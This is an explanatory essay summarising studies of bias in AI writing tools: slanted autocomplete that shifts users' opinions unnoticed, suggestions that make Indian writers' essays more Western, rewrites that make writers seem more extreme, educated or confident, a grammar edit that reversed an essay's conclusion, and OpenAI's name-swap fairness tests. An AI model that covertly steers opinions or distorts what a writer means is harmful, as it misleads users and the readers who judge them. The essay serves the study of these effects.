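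Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes a first experiment in which 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. A third group read a list of the model's arguments before writing without an assistant. The 2023 study had no such third group, so its assistant might have changed minds simply by telling people something new.

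On a scale from 1 to 5, people who used the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than the unaided writers. The assistant also had a stronger effect than the list, so writing with suggestions seems to influence people beyond the arguments themselves, though it is hard to tell why. Repetition and timing could explain some of the difference, because the list appeared once, before people started writing, while the suggestions kept appearing as they decided what to say.

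The shift also occurred among the roughly 30% of assistant users who accepted no suggested words. These users chose to accept nothing, so they are not a random sample to compare with the unaided group, but this probably makes the shift look smaller than it was. In the social media experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, those who accepted nothing would have started out further from the assistant's position. Counting only accepted suggestions would probably miss some of the influence.

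In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, GPT-4, took the liberal side on some topics and the conservative side on others. The researchers had recorded each person's opinion weeks earlier, so they could measure how it changed instead of only comparing groups at the end. The opinions of people who used the assistant moved towards its side, while those of the control group did not.

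Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a suggestion that completed "In my view" with an argument that the death penalty violates the Eighth Amendment. About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". That wording is again ambiguous, and a constitutional argument is reasonable. But most participants also rejected the idea that the assistant had influenced their thinking, which is harder to attribute to wording.

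### Warnings before and after

Since so few people noticed the slant, the researchers expected that pointing it out would help. In the second experiment, they warned some participants about the bias before writing, so that they could discount the suggestions as they read them. They told others immediately afterwards, so that they could correct their opinions before reporting them. Neither warning reduced the shift in opinion. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying that "nothing helped" when they told people to be careful.

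This is stronger evidence against a large benefit from warnings than against a small one. If the researchers divided the 1,097 people evenly into four groups, each had about 274, and the study could easily have missed a warning that reduced the shift by a fifth. The result also applies only to general notices. Science News compares the warning to the line under ChatGPT's text box saying that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that a warning might have to appear beside the biased suggestion to work.

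An experiment with chatbots also suggests that noticing bias offers little protection against it. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Democrats and Republicans discussed political topics and a city budget with a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. When asked directly whether the chatbot was biased, 54% of those who had used a slanted one said it probably or definitely was. These people were influenced about as much as those who had missed the bias. However, the sample was small for this comparison, and people who spot bias may also differ from others in how easily they are persuaded.

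The 54% is well above the 10% and 30% in the social media experiment, perhaps partly because the question was more direct. It is also hard to interpret because Fisher and colleagues' analysis leaves out how many people thought the neutral chatbot was biased. If half of them did, 54% would be little better than guessing.

### From recalling ideas to judging suggestions

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examines how a suggestion can influence someone who rejects it. The researchers interviewed 19 people immediately after they had written about social media with a slanted assistant. The interviewer replayed each session, paused when a suggestion appeared, and asked what the writer had been thinking.

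People normally begin such a task by searching their memory for experiences and arguments, then look for words. The assistant interrupted that search with a suggestion after a pause of a second or two. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," one participant said. Writers then decided whether to accept the suggestion, usually by asking whether they agreed with it. Those who accepted it often shortened it or added an example from their own lives, which made the assistant's idea feel like theirs.

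Checking whether each sentence is true or agreeable is a poor way to detect a slant. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because "they weren't wrong". Each suggestion was a fair point, but together they were biased because none were in favour of social media. Writers who disagree with the assistant's view already have some of the missing points in mind, which may be why they notice the slant more often.

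Participants felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion. One said he had not been influenced, since he had turned some suggestions down. But people can reject a suggestion and still write about its subject. Another participant, who disliked the assistant's praise of social media, wrote rebuttals to it, so the assistant still influenced which points the post discussed.

The researchers also reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment, 462 of them by unaided writers. Because it uses the same data, the reanalysis does not independently confirm the earlier result. On average, people with the assistant took 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner than unaided writers. Suggestions were on their screens for around 110 seconds. The unaided writers' natural pauses would have triggered suggestions for only 72 seconds if the same software had been running.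 The researchers attribute the difference to time spent evaluating suggestions.

A writer who saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as loneliness, had almost four times the odds of covering it in the post. The odds of writing about it in their own words were 1.65 times as high. These ratios probably exaggerate the assistant's influence, because it continued whatever the writer had started, so someone who began a sentence about loneliness would get suggestions about loneliness. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem and also shows an effect. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than unaided writers did.

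Naaman, who worked on all three of these studies, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help. Nobody has yet tested this habit against a warning, but if the explanation in *Reactive Writers* is right, it should protect writers better, because they finish searching their memory before they see the first suggestion.

### Planted slants and ordinary ones

A sceptic could accept these results and still object that ordinary writing assistants have no hidden instructions to condemn social media. Jakesch and colleagues made the slant strong on purpose and expect most commercial products to express less definite opinions. Their 86% cannot be used to estimate how often users encounter biased assistants, because it measures how well the researchers' own instructions worked.

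The objection has less force against the findings on noticing. When a user of an ordinary product reports no bias, a researcher cannot tell whether there was none or the user missed it. A researcher who plants the bias knows it is there. Given these experiments, a lack of complaints is weak evidence that an assistant's suggestions don't favour one opinion, especially if its users already hold that opinion. A milder slant should be even harder to notice in a single session, though someone who uses the product for months has more chances to see a pattern. The results may not apply to slurs or wrong pronouns, which a person can recognise from one suggestion.

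The size of the influence is harder to generalise to ordinary assistants. In the social media experiment, full-sentence suggestions for the intended side outnumbered those against it by at least 80 percentage points. Suppose an ordinary assistant favoured one side by 55% to 45%, a gap of 10 points. If influence grew in proportion to the gap, the share of people calling social media good would rise by about 1.25 points, compared with 10 points in the experiment (from 35% to 45%). A study would need roughly 23,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such a small rise. The proportional relationship is only an assumption, but the example shows why researchers use strong slants.

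An effect too small for such experiments to detect could still matter if millions of people use the same model every day. Naaman points out that swaying 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could change the outcome of an election. The shift in attitudes would have to last until polling day and change votes. The experiments measured attitudes shortly after a single writing session, so they do not show whether the shift would fade or accumulate.

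Some of these studies also found slants that nobody had built in, such as the restaurant keyboard's leaning towards praise. Fisher and colleagues' neutral chatbot moved both Democrats and Republicans towards the liberal side on two little-known issues, although learning about the issues may have been enough to cause the shift. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), writers who were told how AI assistance had changed how they came across to readers objected to many of the changes but still preferred the AI-assisted text.

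## Ordinary assistants that make writers sound more Western or more privileged

In those experiments, researchers told the assistants which side to take. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked GPT-4o only for short completions on the writer's topic, and the first festival it suggested was always Christmas.

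The researchers recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans through Prolific, keeping only people who had lived all their lives in one country. They randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to write with suggestions, and the others wrote unaided. Everyone wrote at least 50 words in English on each of four topics: a favourite food, a favourite celebrity or public figure, a favourite festival or holiday, and an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave.

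The first food GPT-4o suggested was always pizza or sushi. For Indian writers, the first celebrity it suggested was almost always Western, and never the person they ended up writing about. The researchers saw the same pattern with and without "Give American suggestions" in the instructions. The model began with Western examples and switched to Indian ones once the text provided Indian context.

### One suggestion, two encounter rates

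Of the 24 Indians who wrote unaided, three chose Christmas as their favourite festival. At that rate, the assistant's first suggestion, Christmas, would be another culture's festival for about 88% of Indian writers. An American who prefers Thanksgiving would also get the wrong holiday, but one from the same culture. Nationality is only a rough guide, since Indian Christians celebrate Christmas too and it may be foreign to an American Muslim. Still, a single encounter rate for this assistant would average a rate near 90% for Indians with one near zero for Americans, so it would not describe either group.

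The result also depends on whether we count suggestions or writers. The 65 people who had the assistant saw 12,015 suggestions, or about 46 per essay. If only the first suggestion in a festival essay was a misfit, misfits would make up about 2% of the suggestions, yet most Indian writers would see one.

Indian participants accepted 25% of the suggestions in an average essay, and Americans accepted 19%. Suggested text made up 53% of the Indians' essays and 42% of the Americans'. Agarwal and colleagues also report that Indians had to edit more, because they changed or deleted at least one accepted suggestion in 63.5% of their essays, compared with 59.4% for Americans. The evidence for this is weak, because the researchers drew 100 random resamples of each group's essays and tested them as if they were new observations. With enough resamples, this method can make almost any gap statistically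 significant. A rough 95% interval for the difference, based on the real number of essays, runs from −8 to 16 percentage points.

### How the essays converged

The researchers turned each essay into an embedding and compared pairs of essays on the same topic. The average similarity between an Indian's essay and an American's was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Essays also became more alike within each country, so part of the increase must come from everyone borrowing phrases from the same model.

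To see which group's writing shifted more towards the other's, the researchers compared aided essays from each country with unaided essays from the other. Suggestions made the Indians' essays more similar to the Americans' unaided essays by 0.22 standard deviations, and the Americans' essays more similar to the Indians' by 0.12. This is consistent with a pull towards Western writing, but the difference is small. The researchers also treated thousands of pairs of essays as independent in their tests, although only 118 people wrote the essays.

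A classifier that guessed the writer's country gives clearer evidence. It was right for 90.6% of essays written without suggestions and 83.5% of those written with them. For the leave emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Guessing "Indian" every time would have been right for 55% of the aided emails, so the suggestions had removed most of what distinguished the two groups. Leave emails don't need to mention a favourite dish or festival, so they probably became more alike in their phrasing. Better grammar probably doesn't explain the whole change, because errors fell by a similar amount in both groups.

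There is less evidence that the suggestions changed what people chose to write about. Three Indians with the assistant chose sushi, and none without it did. If three of the 60 Indians would have chosen sushi anyway, all three would end up in the larger, aided group by chance about 21% of the time. The share choosing Christmas was about the same without suggestions (12.5%) as with them (13.9%). The share choosing an Indian public figure was 54% without suggestions and 44% with them, a gap that could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

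The researchers' examples suggest that the suggestions changed how writers described a festival or dish more than which one they chose. One unaided writer described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali, and another described biryani made in the Malabar style with nutmeg. With suggestions, Diwali became a time of family gatherings and "happiness and warmth", and biryani had "rich flavors and spices". These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the change was. None of the generic phrases is false, so they would pass a sentence-by-sentence check, as the one-sided points about social media did. The survey afterwards covered background and values, so it doesn't show how many writers perceived bias.

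### Names, dialect and a feeling of fit

Some cultural mismatches are much easier to notice. For *Should AI Mimic People?*, Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Black Americans and watched them write. Participants spent three minutes in Google Docs typing gossip as they would text it to a best friend, and then discussed the corrections. The interviewer pasted the text into ChatGPT and asked it to continue in the same tone and vernacular.

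Participants complained that spelling checkers underlined names common among Black Americans, including their own. One expected autocorrect to change "fleek" (as in "on fleek", slang for perfect) to "flake", and concluded that the software "wasn't built for us". Participants had mixed reactions to ChatGPT's attempts at African American Vernacular English. One gave it an "A for effort", while another was reminded of Black characters in 1970s films and called the continuation "almost disrespectful". Some wanted assistants to learn to use the dialect well, and others wanted the dialect to stay within the community. The crowd workers in Lucy and colleagues' study had also disagreed about dialect.

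Names are an extreme case of some users meeting bias far more often than others. A woman whose name a spelling checker does not recognise may see it underlined in every document, while a man called Michael never sees his underlined. She also knows at once that the software is wrong. However, the checker may work from a word list, and then the error comes from the list rather than from anything a language model learned from crowd-sourced text.

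Thirteen participants are too few to show how common these experiences are. The lead researcher recruited them through personal networks and group chats, and all but one were under 35. The interviewers also asked about Black American culture before asking how well the tools fitted it, which may have brought complaints to mind. Many participants still valued the tools, particularly for professional emails.

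An assistant's style might also suit some people better than others. In *The Role of Inclusion, Control, and Ownership in Workplace AI-Mediated Communication* (Kadoma, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2023), 738 Americans wrote to a manager asking for a promotion, either unaided or with suggestions that the researchers had made hesitant or self-assured. The researchers expected women and gender minorities to feel less included by the self-assured assistant, since studies of workplace talk associate assertiveness with men. But 69% of them agreed that it "was made for people like me", compared with 63% for the hesitant one. Men answered almost identically, and neither style nor gender had a significant effect.

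The assistant's style did affect how much control people felt. About 61% of those with the hesitant assistant felt a lot or a great deal of control over the writing process, compared with about 48% of those with the self-assured one. The self-assured assistant's users also took more of their text from it.

In an unplanned analysis, Kadoma and colleagues combined participants' sense of control and ownership into a five-point score. Among the women and gender minorities who felt least included, their model predicts a score about 2.8 points lower for an email made up entirely of suggestions than for one with none. Among those who felt most included, the predicted drop is only 0.1. Participants answered all these questions after writing, so feeling in control may have made them feel included, rather than the other way around. But if feeling included does protect their sense of control and ownership,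 people who feel that an assistant suits them could let it write most of an email without feeling that they had lost either.

### How readers saw the writers

A writer's own feelings are also weak evidence of the impression the text makes. Röttger and colleagues measured that impression with separate groups of readers. In their main study, 1,501 British adults each considered three political propositions, such as whether Britain should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. For each proposition, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the writer's own paragraph.

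The researchers asked the writers to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion. The writers changed only 23% of these paragraphs, and usually changed very little. Another 10,017 people then rated ten paragraphs each, without knowing that AI was involved. Follow-up studies brought the totals to 2,939 writers and 11,091 raters. The main analysis left out the 15.7% of cases in which the writer preferred their own paragraph, since few people would send a text they liked less.

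| How the writer or text came across | Change with AI assistance |
|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 points |
| Optimistic | +9.6 points |
| Clear | +9.5 points |
| Relevant | +8.7 points |
| Confident | +7.8 points |
| Politically extreme | +4.5 points |
| Friendly | +4.5 points |
| Angry | −3.7 points |
| Open to changing their mind | −0.8 points |
| More educated | Odds × 5.3 |
| Higher income | Odds × 4.4 |
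| Native speaker of English | Odds × 4.1 |
| White | Odds × 1.1 |

The points are on a scale from 0 to 100. If readers took 80% of unaided writers for native speakers, for example, odds 4.1 times as high would raise that to 94%. Odds 1.1 times as high would raise 80% to only 81%, so the shift in apparent race was tiny. The changes in apparent education, income and native language were large. Readers' impressions also became less accurate, as measured against what writers said about themselves.

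Giving the model more of the writer's own text reduced the changes but did not remove them. Across the 20 traits measured in points, the average change was 10.5 points when the model saw only a rating, 6.0 when it improved a full paragraph, and 4.8 when it rewrote one. The three models differed little. Röttger and colleagues think the most likely cause, which they did not test, is the human raters' influence on training, since raters may like text that sounds confident, informed and upbeat. If they are right, this bias comes more from the raters than from the people who wrote the web text.

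A model asked to correct grammar can also change what a text means. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three models student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. One student had concluded that the perks did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America was not ready. Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed the comparison, saying that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and removed the "perhaps". The models had also received an expert's feedback on each essay, which may have led them to change more than the grammar.

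### What happened when researchers tried to reduce the changes

Röttger and colleagues asked the writers in the main study to rate how acceptable various changes would be, from 0 to 100. Making their writing clearer scored 80.8 on average, while making their political views seem more extreme scored 35.0. Writers generally disliked the idea of AI changing their apparent opinions, emotions or background. Yet they preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63% of cases.

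Perhaps they did not know that such changes happen. The researchers tested this with 669 new writers, some of whom saw pop-up notices, for instance that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The notices had no significant effect on how often people edited or preferred the AI's text. Like the failed warnings about slanted suggestions, the notices were general and did not point to specific text on the screen.

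The researchers then tried to stop AI from making opinions seem more extreme, in a study with 769 writers and 2,543 readers. Adding a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the effect. Opinions seemed 6.2 points more extreme with the instruction and 7.4 points more extreme without it.

A method called reranking worked better. It left the writing model unchanged but added two models that the researchers had trained on readers' ratings from the main study. One predicted how readers would place a draft on a scale from 0 (strongly against the proposition) to 100 (strongly in favour). The other used the writer's list of reasons to predict how readers would place the writer's own paragraph. The software generated several drafts and picked the one with the smallest weighted gap in extremity, where

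gap = |draft's predicted position − 50| − |writer's predicted position − 50|.

Suppose the writer's predicted position is 70, which is 20 points from the middle. A draft at 85 is 35 points from the middle, so its gap is 15. A draft at 64 has a gap of −6. The software multiplied the size of positive gaps by 0.688 and of negative gaps by 0.448, because more writers objected to seeming too extreme than too moderate. The penalties are 10.3 and 2.7, so the software would choose the draft at 64. One weakness of the formula is that a draft at 30, which is equally strong on the opposite side, would get a perfect score of zero, although a model working from the writer's reasons should seldom produce such a draft.

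Reranking drafts to favor less extreme ones cut the increase in extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4. It also lowered the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI's paragraph from 58.9% to 48.8%, probably because readers tend to see extreme writers as confident and clear too. Reranking reduced the gains in apparent confidence and clarity, which writers had wanted, by about 27% each. A company that made this correction could therefore lose users to a competitor that did not.

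### Trust and persuasion

Two further experiments, in June 2026, tested whether these impressions affect what readers do. In one, 802 readers received 20p for each paragraph they read and decided how much to entrust to its author. They believed the author would receive three times the amount they entrusted and could return some of it. Readers entrusted 1.56p more to AI-assisted writers than to unaided ones. In the other, 7,996 readers gave their opinions before and after reading, and AI-assisted paragraphs moved those opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than unaided paragraphs did.

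The researchers chose pairs of paragraphs, one written with AI help and one without, in which AI had changed the writer's image either very little or a great deal. In the pairs with little change, the advantage in trust was 0.58 points and the advantage in persuasion was not significant. In the pairs with a large change, the advantage was 2.49 points in trust and 2.87 points in persuasion.

These results do not show that larger distortions cause more trust, because the researchers did not randomly assign the amount of distortion. In the main study, AI changed a writer's image most when the original paragraph was weak, so in the pairs with a large change, the AI's paragraph may have done well partly because it was compared with a poor one. The average advantages do not have this problem, but they come from pairs at the two extremes and may not match those for a typical paragraph.

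### Why one writer cannot see the pattern

Readers rated AI-assisted writers 7.8 points higher for confidence on average, but ratings varied widely, with standard deviations of 24.1 for unaided paragraphs and 20.5 for aided ones. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a random aided paragraph would get a higher confidence rating than a random unaided one about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% if the assistant had no effect. Like the age gap in ChatGPT's résumés, this difference can't be seen in a single text.

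Writers also lack the information that readers' ratings provide. They already know their own income, education and first language, so when they reread their paragraph they have no reason to notice what a stranger would infer from it. Similarly, participants in Agarwal and colleagues' study who used the assistant never saw the Diwali essay they would have written without it.

Some effects appear only across a collection of texts. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had three models polish Reddit stories and research abstracts from before ChatGPT. In most comparisons, the polished texts varied less in complexity, and the significant falls in variance ranged from 21% to 50%. Each author could be happy with a polished story while the collection lost much of its variety. The content mostly survived,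 according to a measure of similarity between the original and polished texts. But such a score can stay high when an edit reverses the meaning of one clause, as the grammar edit did in the essay about self-driving cars.

### Users choose this text and benefit from it

The obvious reply is that people are entitled to sound better than they do unaided, and there is good evidence for it. Writers in the main study had already written their own paragraphs, so saving effort cannot explain why some preferred the AI's version. Of those who preferred it, 52% said it reflected their opinion better. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the assistant reduced writing time by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans. Someone who speaks English as a second language may also be glad if an employer cannot tell that from their writing.

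Writers who seem least confident may gain the most apparent confidence. Röttger and colleagues found that writers who started at the 10th percentile gained 18.3 points, while those who started at the 90th gained 2.6. Part of that difference may be statistical, because a paragraph that happened to get harsh readers would tend to score higher with new readers anyway. But the overall spread of confidence ratings also narrowed, which suggests that some of the difference is real.

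The reply is weaker where the assistant harms people other than the writer. Readers did not choose the assistant, and they formed less accurate impressions of the writers. Preferring a paragraph also doesn't mean accepting every change in it. A writer may choose the AI's version because it is clearer and get the more extreme opinion along with it. The drop in preference under reranking shows that clarity and extremity are hard to separate with present methods, not that writers want to seem extreme.

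Writers would make a better-informed choice if they could see the likely impression beforehand, but none of the five studies tested this. The models used for reranking could in principle predict that impression. But on paragraphs they had not seen, their predictions of a writer's apparent position were off by an average of 6 points for drafts and 9 points for the writer's own text. The increase in extremity they would need to detect averaged 4.5 points in the main study, so many warnings about individual paragraphs would be wrong.

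## How often ChatGPT's answers change with the user's name

A person who asks ChatGPT for a story cannot see the one it would have written for someone with a different name, but OpenAI can generate both. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study by OpenAI researchers, compares such answers across millions of real interactions, covering 66 kinds of task and six of the company's models. Because it uses real requests, the study can estimate how often a bias arises in ordinary use, which fixed-prompt benchmarks cannot do.

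First-person fairness means fairness towards the person using the chatbot, such as whether a woman who asks ChatGPT to improve her résumé gets the same help as a man would. Most earlier research on fairness concerned institutions that use AI to judge other people, for example by screening their résumés.

### One request, two names

The researchers use a counterfactual comparison, in which they run the same request twice and change only the user's name. They take a real request and generate one answer after telling the model that the user is called John, and another after telling it that the user is called Amanda. GPT-4o then receives the request and both answers, without the names, and judges whether giving one answer to men and the other to women would reinforce a harmful stereotype. To check GPT-4o's judgments, the researchers have people judge some of the same pairs.

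According to OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), GPT-4o analysed the private conversations and passed only general trends to the researchers. The human raters, whose ratings were used to check GPT-4o's, worked on publicly available chats. The check therefore assumes that GPT-4o is about as accurate on private requests as on public ones.

OpenAI expects ChatGPT to adapt to its users, and the grader counts only differences that reflect a harmful stereotype. In one of OpenAI's examples, the user types only "hi". Jack gets "How's it going?" and Jill gets "How is your day going?" This difference is harmless, but any such change would count as unfair under the strict invariance principle that Lucy and colleagues described.

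### Subtracting coincidences

ChatGPT chooses its words partly at random, so two answers would usually differ even if both users were called Amanda. One story might be about a nurse and the other about a pilot, and half the time Amanda would get the nurse by chance. Eloundou and colleagues remove such coincidences by subtracting the stereotypes that point the wrong way:

net stereotype rate = (*F* − *R*) ÷ *N*.

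*N* is the number of pairs. *F* (forward) is the number of pairs in which the answers given to the named users fit a harmful stereotype, and *R* (reverse) is the number in which the answers would fit one if the users swapped them.

Suppose the grader examines 100,000 pairs. Chance makes 1,000 pairs look stereotyped in each direction, and the names cause another 100 in the forward direction. *F* is then 1,100, *R* is 1,000, and the net rate is 100 ÷ 100,000, or 0.1%.

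The subtraction also cancels many of the grader's mistakes. If only one pair in 1,000 contains a real case, a grader that wrongly flags 1% of the others produces about ten false alarms for each real case. These cancel out if they fall equally in both directions, but the subtraction can't correct for stereotypes the grader misses. If the grader missed 20 of the 100 real cases in the example, the measured rate would be 0.08% instead of 0.1%.

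Measuring such a small difference takes a lot of data. With the numbers in the example, the researchers would need about two million pairs to estimate the rate to within 0.02 percentage points, far more than any of the user studies could supply.

The net rate also leaves out stereotypes that appear whatever the user's name. If ChatGPT makes the nurse a woman in both John's story and Amanda's, the pair counts as zero because the stereotype is the same in both. An assistant that suggests "him" for an engineer to every user would also score zero. The grader would probably also miss small shifts that appear only on average, such as the age gap in ChatGPT's résumés.

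### Results for the models of 2024

On average across all tasks, the grader found harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases. The rate reached about 1% in some domains on older models. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the most biased of the six models, and the newer models stayed below 1% on every task. Names made no difference to the overall quality of the answers, including their accuracy.

Long, open-ended answers were more likely to contain a stereotype, and of the requests tested, "Write a story" produced stereotypes most often. Users with female-sounding names also got stories with female protagonists more often. A woman might welcome that, though perhaps not when she is writing a bedtime story for her son. The grader also flagged occasional differences in tone, language complexity and detail.

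OpenAI also reports that less than 1% of the differences caused by names reflected a harmful stereotype. This figure is easy to confuse with the first, which is a share of all cases. If harmful stereotypes occurred in 0.1% of all cases, names must have changed the answer in more than 10% of cases, nearly always harmlessly. This is a rough inference because OpenAI's wording is loose.

The grader, GPT-4o, agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time on gender and less often on race and ethnicity. It also found fewer harmful stereotypes about race than about gender. That could mean ChatGPT treated racial groups more evenly, or that the grader was worse at recognising racial stereotypes. The lower agreement on race makes the second explanation hard to dismiss.

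Eloundou and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards preferred answers, reduced these biases significantly.

### From one answer to 500

If each answer independently has a 0.1% chance of containing a stereotype caused by the user's name, the chance of at least one in 500 answers is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

Someone who asks ChatGPT ten things a week would reach 500 in about a year. The 39% is the chance of receiving such an answer, but the chance of noticing one is much lower. Amanda's story about a nurse may be perfectly good, and she would recognize the bias only by comparing it with John's story about a pilot, which she never sees. OpenAI also considers individual users unlikely to notice these differences.

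A user's answers are probably not independent, because people tend to make the same kinds of request. One user might ask only for spreadsheet formulas, while another asks for a bedtime story every night. Suppose that 10% of users ask only for stories and get a stereotyped answer 1% of the time, and that other users never get one. The average rate is still 0.1%, but almost every story-writer gets at least one stereotyped answer in 500. Answers within a conversation also depend on each other, since a character who starts as a nurse remains a nurse in the next chapter.

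ChatGPT must also have access to the user's name, and OpenAI points out that not everyone shares theirs. The table shows how much these assumptions matter. The 15% in the last two rows is invented for illustration.

| Assumption | Users with at least one case in 500 answers |
|---|---|
| Every answer has a 0.1% risk | 39% |
| Every answer has a 1% risk | 99% |
| 10% of users have a 1% risk per answer, the others none | 10% |
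| 0.1% risk, with the name known in a random 15% of answers | 7% |
| 0.1% risk, with the name always known for 15% of users and never for the others | 6% |

At a rate of 0.1%, 500 answers contain half a case on average, whether the cases are independent or concentrated among a few people. In the story-writing example, each of those few people gets about five cases.

### Scores for newer models

OpenAI made the comparison part of its standard tests but changed it, so the results can't be compared directly with those from 2024. The system card for GPT-5.5, a safety report published with the model in April 2026, describes more than 600 prompts on which GPT-4o-mini had shown high rates of bias. OpenAI considers them about ten times as hard as ordinary traffic, so it divides the result by ten. GPT-4o still does the grading.

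| Model | Published score | Implied rate on the hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.0128 | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.00997 | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.0088 | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0112 | 11.2% |

OpenAI describes the published score as the expected difference in biased answers between male and female names. Read as a percentage, GPT-5.5's score is 1.12%, about 11 times the 2024 average. This does not mean GPT-5.5 is more biased than its predecessors, because the prompts were selected from those GPT-4o-mini failed, ten is an approximate figure, and OpenAI expects less bias in typical use. The selection could also make newer models look less biased than they are, because it excludes prompts that elicit stereotypes from GPT-5.5 but did not from GPT-4o-mini.

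The scores are more useful for comparing the four models with each other, and they show no clear trend. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 is on par with GPT-5.1 and within the margin of error of the other two. The GPT-5.6 system card, from mid-2026, describes the same test but shows the results in a chart without stating the numbers. Neither card gives a new rate for ordinary traffic, so the 0.1% figure still describes models from 2024.

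### A company that grades itself

OpenAI defined what counts as a harmful stereotype, tested its own products and used its own model, GPT-4o, as the grader. GPT-4o may share blind spots with the models it grades, as GPT-4 did in Bai and colleagues' test. Using the same grader for two years makes the scores easier to compare over time, but it also keeps any blind spots.

The human ratings partly answer this objection, as does the paper's comparison with grading models from other laboratories. OpenAI also published the system messages, the hidden instructions that give ChatGPT the user's name, so that outsiders can try the method on their own requests. But outsiders cannot repeat the test on private conversations, and the 0.1% is an estimate of real use because it comes from those conversations.

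OpenAI had good reasons to do the work itself. No one else has ChatGPT's traffic, and giving millions of private chats to an outside team would create a serious privacy problem. OpenAI also published the results for its worst model. An independent auditor could resolve most of the objection to OpenAI evaluating its own product by defining a harmful stereotype and choosing the grader, while OpenAI ran the software and kept the conversations.

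The study was also limited mainly to English text, names common in the United States, two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. OpenAI acknowledges that other information about a user probably affects the answers too.

### Wording as a cue

The way a person phrases a request is one such piece of information. *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) used 427 real requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Of these, 200 were for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters. GPT-4 rewrote each request in two ways. One version used features that linguists have found more often in women's writing: hedges such as "maybe", tag questions such as "isn't it?", "we" instead of "I", and adjectives such as "lovely". The other version was blunt. For a sailing instructor's cover letter, the first version included the words "maybe we could work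 together to sort of polish up", and the second was a direct order to make the text better.

Four models then answered both versions. The replies to the women-associated wording tended to use shorter words, be easier to read and be less formal. The pattern was clearest in emails. Mistral's job applications barely differed, and there were too few resignation letters to conclude much. The number of words differed significantly only in GPT-4's emails, although the abstract describes the replies to the women-associated wording as shorter.

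In a second experiment, the researchers added "Sign off as" and a common man's or woman's name to each request. The averages below come from their GPT-4 figures. Grade level is the year of American schooling a reader needs, and a higher reading-ease score means easier text.

| Measure of the reply | Women-associated wording | Men-associated wording | Woman's name | Man's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
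| Emails, grade level | 9.6 | 9.9 | 9.7 | 9.8 |
| Emails, reading ease | 53.0 | 51.4 | 51.7 | 52.7 |
| Job applications, grade level | 13.3 | 13.7 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Job applications, reading ease | 34.3 | 30.7 | 32.6 | 32.4 |

The wording had a significant effect, but the names did not. The paper calls the effect of wording large, though it is less than half a school year in both kinds of document.

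The result for names is compatible with OpenAI's. At a rate of 0.1%, 427 pairs would contain less than one harmful stereotype on average, so this experiment was too small to detect the bias that OpenAI measured. OpenAI's method changes only the name and keeps the request identical, so it cannot measure the effect of wording. If women and men tend to phrase requests differently, ChatGPT could give them systematically different answers and still score zero on the name test.

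### How far the wording result goes

A model might just be copying the style of the request. Van Koevering and Field checked this by using features of the prompts to predict the same features of the replies. The complexity of the prompt explained at most 34% of the variation in the complexity of the reply, and usually much less. Dunham (2026) reports this finding in *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work*, writing that mirroring accounts for at most about a third of the differences.

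That reading is too strong. Replies vary mainly because the requests do, since a note to a professor differs from a visa application however politely the user asks. Copying could therefore explain little of the overall variation but all of a small gap between two versions of the same request. To rule that out, the researchers would need to show that the gap remains between prompts of equal complexity, which these regressions did not test. In a separate analysis, hedges and similar features carried over from the prompts explained only part of the gap.

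Raters also found the women-associated prompts less realistic, scoring them 3.35 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.33 for the men-associated versions and 4.37 for real prompts. The rewritten email requests averaged nine hedges each, compared with about three in the blunt versions. Only about 5% of the real WildChat prompts the researchers examined contained a hedge, and fewer than 1% contained a tag question. The models may have been reacting partly to odd prompts, and the average woman's request would presumably have a weaker effect. The researchers also never knew the sex of the people who wrote the original requests, and a man who hedges should get the same plain reply.

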